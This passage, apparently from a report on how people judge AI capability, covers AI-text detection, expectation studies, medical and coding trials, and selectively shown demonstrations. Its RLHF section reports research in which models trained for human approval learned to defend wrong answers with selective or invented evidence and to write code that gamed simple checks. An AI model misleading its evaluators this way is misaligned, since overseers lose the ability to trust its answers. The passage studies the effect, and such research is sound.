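Four readers who didn't use language models for writing recognised 57% of the AI articles but mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI, which is close to guessing. They still rated their certainty at 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used these models for writing recognised 93% of the AI articles and mistook about 4% of the human ones for AI. Across all the experiments, the majority vote of these five was wrong on one article out of 300, even though the researchers had altered some of the AI articles to make them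 harder to detect.

The sample was only five people. The researchers started with one frequent user who had done almost perfectly in a first trial, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. The result is therefore better evidence of how good people can get at this than of how well frequent users do in general. Even these experts were not equally reliable. One recognised at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three experiments, but only 17% when OpenAI's newer o1-pro wrote them, and none when the researchers had also told o1-pro to write more like a human. This reader had relied too heavily on informality as a sign of a human author.

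Other studies found that familiarity with AI had a weaker effect or none. In both displaced tests, judges who said they knew more about language models or used them more often were no more accurate, and Hager and colleagues note that the San Diego experiments found no consistent effect either. In Li and colleagues' speech test, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. In Zhao and colleagues' study, frequent chatbot users did better only when GPT-5 had written the machine answers and the task was to identify the AI answer. In that task, they relied less on length and more on punctuation and typing errors.

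These findings may be compatible. Russell and colleagues' experts read hundreds of words, usually in the model's default style, which they knew from their own work. They recognised words the model often used, such as "testament" and "crucial", and its vaguely optimistic endings. Judges in a Turing test see a few short messages, often from a persona designed to avoid that style. Frequent chatbot users are also a broad group, and someone who asks for recipes every day may never look closely at how a model writes. This explanation remains a guess, because no experiment here gave the same judges both articles and chats.

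If experience does help judges, pass rates from different years are hard to compare. A machine's pass rate could fall as the public learns its habits, even if the machine hasn't changed, and a new model could do better just because it lacks those habits.

### Training on approval

Judges' weaknesses can also shape the models. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model to get high predicted ratings. This rewards correct answers when raters can recognize them, but it also rewards wrong answers that raters mistake for correct ones.

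*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two small models of the time. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to check an answer or ten minutes to check a program, and didn't know whether the model had produced it before or after RLHF.

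The training raised approval by 6 to 9 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward, and by 14 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. The question-answering model learnt to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the few simple checks that evaluators usually tried. This was partly because the researchers had rewarded it for passing each program's two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human approval.

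In one version of the question task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% after the model was trained for approval. Even if they had accepted every correct answer, they would have been only 2.4 times as likely (1 / 0.41) to accept a correct answer as a wrong one before the training, and 1.5 times as likely (1 / 0.65) afterwards. Training the model for approval had made approval weaker evidence of correctness. The evaluators' overall error rate rose from 43% to 59%, which is higher than the 50% expected from guessing at random between two options.

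These models had about seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems even then, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The time limits also mattered, because the evaluators had three minutes to find the information they needed while a model argued for the wrong answer. The passages did contain that information, since the correct answers came from groups of readers with no time limit.

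## Experiments comparing expected with actual performance

After a few exchanges with a language model, people decide what else they can trust it with. Researchers can test these decisions by recording what people expect a model to do and then checking what it does.

### How one answer changes expectations about others

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied one step in this process, in which a person sees a model answer one question and then revises their estimate of the chance that it will answer a different question correctly. The researchers call the rule people follow in making this revision the human generalization function.

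In the experiment, people estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered another question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples of these judgments. The questions came from 79 tasks in two collections that researchers use to test language models. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects such as mathematics and law, and BIG-Bench Hard contains tasks meant to be difficult for language models.

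When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those. As a result, the data exaggerate how often one answer affects expectations about another, but they are good for studying which answers do.

The changes followed a pattern. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when people would revise their estimates. Given two pairs of questions, only one of which had led people to revise, BERT picked the correct pair about 81% of the time.

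Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after seeing a wrong answer, and a 32% chance after a right one. Question difficulty also seemed to matter. In one example, a right answer to an easy question about colours did little to change expectations about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change them.

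A person who gets an easy question wrong will probably get a hard one wrong too, but a language model can fail the easy question and still answer the hard one. People who judge a model as they would a person can therefore underestimate it. They can also overestimate it. Llama-2 70B, a Meta model, worked out which position a footballer was playing after several players had swapped places, then failed an almost identical problem. Seeing the right answer had made people more confident that the model would solve the other problem.

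### A better model with worse results

Vafa and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how such mistakes can make a better model less reliable in use. One model can do only arithmetic. A broader model, at least as good on every question, can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus.

Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. The user correctly concludes that the narrow model can only do arithmetic, but sees the broader model solve some calculus problems and assumes it can solve them all.

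| Model and user | Questions the user gives it | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Broader model, user trusts it with all mathematics | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Broader model, user knows about the gap | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The broader model is right only 67% of the time in use, compared with 100% for the narrow one. Whether this leaves the user worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful, because the broader model's 200 right answers minus its 100 wrong ones equals the narrow model's 100 right answers. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm, the broader model's mistakes cancel out all of its benefit, and the user would be better off with the narrow model.

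To look for this effect in real models, the researchers tested eight of them. They compared each model's answers with the estimates that people would have made, according to BERT. Each answer got a score:

score = *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *b* is the person's estimate of the chance that it would be right. The weight given to wrong answers, α, is 1 for a user who will rely on a model that is more likely right than wrong, and 99 for a user who wants to be 99% sure. The researchers then rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1. The table shows five of the eight models.

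| Model | User wants to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models for users who could tolerate mistakes and the worst for the most cautious users. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

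The imaginary example shows that a better model can do worse in use, but these results are only weak evidence that GPT-4 did. When α is 99, almost the whole score comes from questions that the model got wrong, so the score is close to the average of 1 − *b* for those questions. People would therefore have given every model, from the much weaker Alpaca to GPT-4, a slightly more than 60% chance of answering correctly on the questions it failed. The scores of those two models differ by only 0.013 on a sample of 500 pairs of questions, which could be noise. The researchers also drew these pairs at random, and a random pair rarely changes people's expectations, so the scores mostly reflect what people expected before they saw any answer.

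All eight models are now old, but strong results on one kind of test can still mislead people about performance on another. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into an index of model capability. In November 2026, it gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two models at the top of its index. Anyone who took the best scores to mean employee-level work would have expected too much.

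### Confidence in individual answers

Users also have to decide whether to believe a particular answer. A language model tends to give correct answers a higher probability, so its internal probabilities offer some guidance, but users normally see only the text.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that language models internally assigned to their answers with people's estimates of whether those answers were right. In the main experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

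The researchers measured two gaps between the models and the people. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely their confidence matched accuracy. If confidence is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers given a 70% chance of being right are right. People's estimates were much less well calibrated than the models' probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people were overconfident. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, while people's estimates were higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

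Some of the overconfidence may have come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right. Participants who were used to asking easier questions could reasonably have expected better. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

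A better explanation is that most of the participants didn't know the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they also had to give their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

A further experiment with 179 people varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations, with a median of 115 words for the long ones and 34 for the short ones. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. Their discrimination score was 54% with long explanations and 57% when answers came with only a statement of the model's confidence and no reasons. People took the longer texts, which were good evidence of formal competence (command of language), as evidence that the answer was correct.

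The researchers also told the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their internal probabilities. People trusted the same answers less when the model expressed doubt, so a hesitant tone could make them underestimate a correct answer. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the internal probability. This suggests that models could help users by expressing doubt only when it is justified, but no participant used such a model. The matched wording also did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate.

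### Medical consultations

A medical consultation is a narrow conversation, and doctors can often check the result later. Many people now have similar conversations with chatbots. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites a March poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI for health information or advice in the past year.

Google built AMIE, a system that questions patients by text and suggests diagnoses. In early studies, trained actors played the patients, and doctors rated AMIE's consultations against those of primary care doctors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMIE's diagnostic reasoning was as good as the primary care doctors' and in some respects better.

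An actor with a prepared case is easier to talk to than a real patient, who may be anxious, describe symptoms in unexpected ways, or know very little about medicine. In a trial by Bean and colleagues, language models identified medical conditions well on their own, but members of the public using the models did not. The users had to decide what to tell the model and which of its suggestions to believe, and a test of the model alone includes neither decision.

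Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE on real patients at a clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment, while a doctor watched and could step in. Eight weeks after the appointment, three doctors reviewed each patient's records to determine a final diagnosis. The analysis covers the 98 patients who kept their appointments.

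AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 cases (90%). That diagnosis was among the first three in 73 cases and first in 55 (56%). Other doctors, who did not know which suggestions came from AMIE, found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's staff in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans. They rated the staff's plans as more practical and cost-effective.

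This is much better evidence about medical ability than a chat with an actor, but the staff's diagnoses were not independent of AMIE's. Staff received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses before seeing the patient, though in 27% of returned surveys they said they hadn't had a chance to read them. AMIE may therefore have improved the staff diagnoses that the researchers compared with its own. In 52 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE's suggestions may also have influenced the diagnosis used to score it.

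The study also covered a restricted group of patients. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental-health complaints. Each patient had to have a single main complaint, speak English as their main language, and use a computer rather than a phone. The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of such stops could plausibly be as high as 3.6%.

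Patients' attitudes to AI improved after they talked to AMIE. They completed the attitude survey right after the chat and a short discussion with the supervising doctor, weeks before anyone had settled the final diagnosis, so the improvement did not come from learning that AMIE had been right.

People who hear about AMIE's results may also expect too much of other chatbots. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". That figure isn't directly comparable with AMIE's results because the questions and marking were different. But AMIE follows a procedure designed for consultations, taking a history and checking its understanding with the patient before it suggests anything, while an ordinary chatbot may answer a user's first question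 immediately.

### Programmers' estimates of their own speed

Patients usually can't check a diagnosis themselves. Experienced programmers are much better placed to judge AI's help with their own work, but they can still get it badly wrong.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers. METR, a non-profit organisation known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete, ran the trial between February and June 2025. The developers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's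 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The table shows the average estimates and what they would mean for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers, after the study | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
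| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

AI slowed the developers down, though they thought it had sped them up by 20%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

Participants predicted fairly well which tasks would take a long time, but they were wrong about the effect of the AI tool. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

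Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for output and check it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might have made the work feel faster, but the researchers could not tell how much this mattered.

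Becker and colleagues think optimism about AI probably contributed to the slowdown. A developer who expects AI to help will use it on tasks where it doesn't, much like the user who gives single-variable calculus to a model that can't do it. They also warn against applying the result to all programming. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers already knew them very well, so an AI had less to contribute.

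### Measurements since early 2025

The slowdown finding is out of date. From August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

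The real speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more developers unwilling to take part.

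A later pilot avoided this problem by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to speed up a model-training program, and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so Fable 5's benefit over using no AI could be larger.

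AI now also seems to be speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's work between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

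Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the output of finished software didn't rise as much. After firms adopted agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for changes. A programmer who notices only the faster coding could easily overestimate what the firm gains.

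Self-reports still seem to overstate the real benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on how METR worded the question. Both answers can be sincere, because people may use AI to quickly make things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to make, such as an interactive display of their data.

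Seven people gave at least two answers that put the value of their work at ten times or more. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The survey is weak evidence about workers in general because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

### When people expect too little

METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey. METR suspects that their estimates were more accurate because they knew how badly the developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their speed. But METR also thinks they may have given that result too much weight. If so, they underestimated the tools they were using a year later because they relied on a sound measurement of early-2025 tools.

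People can also underestimate how well a model writes. In the Finnish-language Turing test, both the researchers and many of the judges expected ChatGPT 5.2 to write worse than it did.

Underestimating a model can be harder to notice than overestimating it. A user who trusts a model with the wrong task may eventually see the mistake, but one who never tries the model on a task won't find out that it would have succeeded. In the calculus example, a user who saw the broader model fail a single-variable problem might reasonably stop using it for calculus and miss 100 correct answers.

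## Public demonstrations and selected results

A public demonstration of an AI system is evidence much like a medical case report, which can establish that one patient recovered after taking a drug but not how often the drug works. A demonstration can reach far more people than an experiment does, and the people who stage it usually choose what to show.

### The 1954 translation machine

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer in New York that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian entered more than sixty sentences, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". In a front-page New York Times story, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) wrote that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown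 linguist behind the project, predicted in IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), that machines might be translating important kinds of text in "five, perhaps three years".

The Georgetown-IBM system had a dictionary of 250 items and six rules (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). The dictionary listed both "coal" and "angle" for the Russian stem "ugl-". The program used codes on the endings to choose "angle" for "-a" and "coal" for "-ya". Another rule translated the ending as "of" and put it in front, giving "of angle".

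The linguists had avoided most of the difficulties of translation. No dictionary entry had more than two English equivalents, and no sentence was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause. Most sentences were about chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns, so a larger dictionary would have let the program translate more of the same kind. About twenty were on other subjects, and the linguists had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for them. Reporters preferred to quote those twenty, which were the least representative of what the program could do.

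In its press release, IBM gave the size of the dictionary and the number of rules, and explained that the linguists had written the sentences first and then coded the dictionary to translate them. Dostert also warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. The harder problem was translating longer and more varied sentences, which needed a different kind of program. But newspapers repeated the figure of 250 words, and a reader could easily think that the remaining work was to add more words. When the Georgetown team got funding for a full-scale project in 1956, it studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

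ALPAC (1966), the report of the funders' review committee, found that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help, although the US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations and understood 29% less. A system descended from Georgetown's had translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". The committee printed this output next to sentences from 1954, which were much easier to read, and called the early results "deceptively encouraging".

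Hutchins thinks ALPAC was wrong to compare the 1954 showcase with full-scale systems. This seems a little unfair, since ALPAC described the showcase's sentences as "simple, or selected, text" and used them to show how such text misleads. But the demonstration had made success look close, and the comparison helped make ten years of real progress look like a decline, because the later systems were attempting something much harder. Nelson (1967) reported that only a few US institutions still had machine translation projects.

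### SHRDLU and the world of blocks

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd finished at MIT in 1971, could discuss a table of toy blocks and move them with a simulated robot arm. Dreyfus (1992), a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, reproduces part of a conversation with it. The user asks the program to look for a block taller than "the one you are holding" and to place it in the box. SHRDLU works out what "one" and "it" refer to, puts down its red block and picks up a taller blue one. Later the user says he owns nothing that supports a pyramid, and asks whether he owns the box. The box has a pyramid in it, so SHRDLU correctly answers no.

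SHRDLU could do far more than ELIZA because it drew valid conclusions from what the user told it. Some researchers saw it as a step towards understanding language in general. When Dreyfus accused the field of stagnation in 1972, reviewers replied that he had ignored recent work of this kind.

Winograd claimed only that SHRDLU understood language "in a limited domain". Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT, called such domains micro-worlds, and wrote that almost every statement about them would be false if applied to the real world. They hoped to build a collection of micro-worlds and learn from it how to represent everyday knowledge. They accepted that even a child's offer to swap a lollipop for a ball involves a very long list of concepts, such as owning, wanting and persuading, but they expected the list to be finite.

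Dreyfus thought the hope of reaching the everyday world by joining micro-worlds together rested on a bad analogy with physics. Physicists can study a simple system in isolation and then build up to complicated ones, because the same basic elements and laws appear in both. But owning something, he argued, makes sense only as part of a life that includes buying, lending and stealing. The program SHRDLU checked whether the user owned a block by looking for the label "owned". Adding more labelled objects would not give it the concept of owning, so Dreyfus concluded that researchers could never reach the everyday world this way.

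SHRDLU's conversation could not settle this dispute, because Minsky and Papert expected such a program to talk well about blocks and Dreyfus had no reason to expect otherwise. Only attempts to extend the method could provide evidence, and by the late 1970s researchers at the best laboratories had largely given up on the method.

Dreyfus was less successful as a forecaster. In 1992, he wrote that neural networks were probably getting their "deserved chance to fail". Today's language models are neural networks, and they can explain why a fox in a fable flatters a crow, which Minsky and Papert used as an example of a hard problem.

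### Google's phone calls and its Gemini video

In May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex, a system that phones businesses. It booked a haircut and spoke to a restaurant, saying "mm-hmm" in the right places, and the people who answered gave no sign of noticing they were talking to a machine. Many listeners concluded that a machine could now hold a phone conversation like a person. Google wrote the same day that Duplex worked only in narrow domains for which it had been deeply trained, and could not hold general conversations. Google didn't say how many calls it had made to get these recordings.

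A year later, the New York Times reported Google's figures for the service in use. People started about 25% of the calls and stepped in during about 15% of the calls that the machine started. Someone at Google's end was involved in about 36% of calls (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15), and the machine handled the other 64% alone. The 64% isn't a success rate, because the machine might have managed some of the calls that people took over, and some of the calls it handled alone may have failed. The figures don't suggest that the 2018 recordings were fake, but they show how little two good recordings can reveal, since these would have sounded the same whether Duplex needed help with 1% of calls or with half of them.

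In December 2023, Google released a video that appeared to show its Gemini model commenting aloud as a person drew and played games in front of a camera. Google disclosed in a note under the video that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. It later confirmed to Bloomberg that it had actually given the model still images and typed prompts.

Google also published some of the prompts, which differed from what the video showed. In the video, a hand makes three gestures and Gemini identifies the game as rock, paper, scissors. The model had actually received three photographs together, with a question about what the person was doing and the hint that it was a game. Recognising a game from three chosen pictures and a hint takes some ability, but much less than following a scene and noticing, unprompted, that a game has begun. The video misled people about what Gemini could do in 2023,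 but not about where the technology was heading, because about a year later companies were offering assistants that could talk about live video.

### Human workers behind Presto Voice

Ordering at a drive-through restaurant is a highly restricted conversation. Presto Automation, a US company, sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that took these orders. Between October 2022 and May 2023, the company told investors in five filings that the product eliminated human order taking. It also reported that more than 95% of orders needed no "intervention".

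The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated Presto and described how its system actually worked in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). In the first version built on Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text, and a worker, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed a worker to enter about 70% of orders. Presto's "non-intervention" rate counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff, so an order that a worker in Manila had entered could still count as free of intervention.

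In January 2023, one Presto executive worried that the company was reporting high accuracy to investors while the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto explained its use of workers only in late 2023, after learning of the investigation. Even by its own definition, the average rate for its technology then turned out to be 85%. A stock analyst who followed the company had thought "non-intervention" meant that no human was involved. In January 2025, the SEC ordered Presto to commit no further violations but did not fine it, after considering the company's poor finances. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings.

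Shieber had raised the possibility of a machine that secretly forwards its questions to a person, and Presto's customers were talking to something close to that. So even a large number of successful orders gave almost no evidence that the software could take an order by itself.

### How selection produces success

A demonstration can mislead even if nobody hides a human operator or edits a video. Suppose a system succeeds one time in five, and its makers try it ten times. The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so they have about an 89% chance of getting at least one success to show. Showing only the best of several attempts, versions or prompts creates a distortion called a selection effect.

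Selecting which results to show weakens the evidence a demonstration provides. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is reliable and succeeds 90% of the time, and a 90% chance that it is unreliable and succeeds 20% of the time. If the makers announce a single attempt in advance and it works, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and the chance that the system is reliable rises to 33%. If they instead make ten attempts and show only one success, the viewer sees the same demonstration, but an unreliable system had an 89% chance of producing at least one success. The ratio is then about 1 / 0.89, or 1.12, and the chance that the system is reliable rises only to 11%.

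A long transcript is not much more reliable as evidence than a short clip. If a model gives a good reply 60% of the time, only about 5% of six-reply conversations will be good throughout. But someone who holds fifty such conversations has a 91% chance of getting at least one.

Users, reporters and critics also select results. Users post the conversations that surprised them, and reporters quote the best lines, as they did in 1954. Critics can post the mistakes, which are easy to find even when a system is usually right. If it answers 95% of simple questions correctly, someone who asks it fifty has a 92% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. A screenshot of that answer, like a screenshot of a success, is a single case and doesn't show how often the system fails.

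Selection also inflates scores, because the highest of many scores is usually partly due to luck. The table assumes that all the versions are equally good and that their scores vary by chance around the true value, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Attempts or versions | Chance of at least one success if each attempt works 20% of the time | How far the top score exceeds the true one, on average |
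|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 points |
| 2 | 36% | 6 points |
| 5 | 67% | 12 points |
| 10 | 89% | 15 points |
| 20 | 99% | 19 points |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 22 points |

The remedy is to test the chosen version again and report only the new result, as Jones and Bergen did after choosing their best persona prompt.

### Llama 4 and private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by LMArena, lets anyone type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into a score for each model. A model that scores 100 points more than another should win about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties.

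In April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this confused users, who didn't find it better than models ranked below it. They were using a different version from the one ranked. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that the entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 head-to-head results and added Meta's public version to the leaderboard, where TechCrunch reported it in 32nd place.

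Both versions belonged to the same model family, so the gap between them shows how little a pleasant conversational style can reveal about anything else. Voters may well have preferred the customised version's answers, but it was a mistake to treat this as a result for the downloadable model.

A few weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. The site allowed companies to test several variants and did not require them to publish all the scores. Several of the researchers disclosed that they work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how much Meta gained by choosing among its variants.

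Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the possible gain, which they give as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The gain depends almost entirely on that spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 averages 1.87, and the best of 50 averages 2.25. Dividing each estimate by the matching number gives the spread it implies.

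| Estimate | Variants tested | Gain | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | 100 points | 65 points |
| Singh and colleagues, account of the simulation | 20 | 50 points | 27 points |
| LMArena | 50 | 11 points | 5 points |

Singh and colleagues also tested this in practice. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine others between them.

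LMArena answered that the first two scores had overlapping margins of error, so they were no evidence of a difference in quality. This is true, but it was already clear because the copies were identical. The experiment showed that luck alone could move a model past four competitors, which benefits a company that may keep the better score. The 38-point gap between the different versions suggests a spread nearer to Singh and colleagues' lower figure than to LMArena's, but it comes from a single pair, and each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 to 30 points.

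LMArena's stronger argument is that the error due to luck shrinks after release, because new users keep voting and their votes aren't affected by the company's earlier choice. If a score based on 3,000 votes is 11 points too high, adding 2,000 new votes reduces the error to about 7 points. LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the company had tested more than ten variants at once. The site's current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow private testing of several variants, but the score of any model tested this way is labeled preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

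If voters really prefer one of 27 variants, it will keep its lead as new votes come in after release. LMArena considers this a benefit because the ranking has helped a company find its best model. That is reasonable if "best" means the model whose answers people prefer, but less reasonable if the ranking is used to judge general capability. A company can also win votes with friendlier or more confident answers, and the experiments on training for approval showed that approval can rise while correctness barely changes.

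New votes wouldn't have solved the Llama 4 problem, because people would have been voting on a model that the public didn't have. Arena now requires companies that offer a model there before its official release to confirm in writing that the released version is identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can retest it.

### What a genuine demonstration proves

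Demonstrations are still useful evidence, because a single genuine success refutes the claim that a machine cannot do something, however many failures came before it. Dostert called the 1954 experiment "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. Hutchins openly describes how the linguists prepared the sentences, but still credits the experiment as the first machine translation to run on a working computer, since all earlier work had been theoretical. Machines did eventually produce useful translations of general text, although decades later than Dostert expected.

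Proof that an AI system can do something matters most when assessing risk. If failures have minor consequences and success is easy to recognise, a person can keep trying. Someone who uses an AI system to break into a computer may not mind that it fails four times out of five, because ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. A mathematician whose computer can check each proof benefits from repeated attempts in the same way. Because repeated attempts make at least one success more likely, a selected demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. Presto's product couldn't take a restaurant customer's order repeatedly and keep the best result, so the relevant measure was its success rate on a single attempt.

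The 1954 demonstration proved that a computer could translate sentences linguists had prepared it for, and the Gemini prompts proved that a model could interpret selected photographs with a hint. Neither proved that the broader ability people thought they saw was possible, though both broader abilities arrived later.

A reader can judge a demonstration much better with these details:

- How many attempts the makers made, and whether they decided which one to show before or after seeing the results. Repeated trials can then give a success rate.
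- Who chose the questions or tasks, and whether the makers knew them while they were still preparing the system.
- Exactly what the system received, including hints, instructions and any images that someone picked out for it.
- What the makers cut, sped up or re-recorded.
- Whether any person helped, including people off the premises, and how the makers define terms such as "automated" and "intervention".
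- Whether the version on show is the one that customers can use, and whose technology it runs on.
- How an older or much simpler system does on the same task.
- Whether outsiders can try the system with questions of their own, and publish the results if it fails.

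## Whether conversational success goes with other abilities

Success on one narrow task is evidence of broad ability, because language models that do well on one test usually do well on others. If conversation is like those other tests, people are right to expect a lot from a model that talks well.

### One score behind many tests

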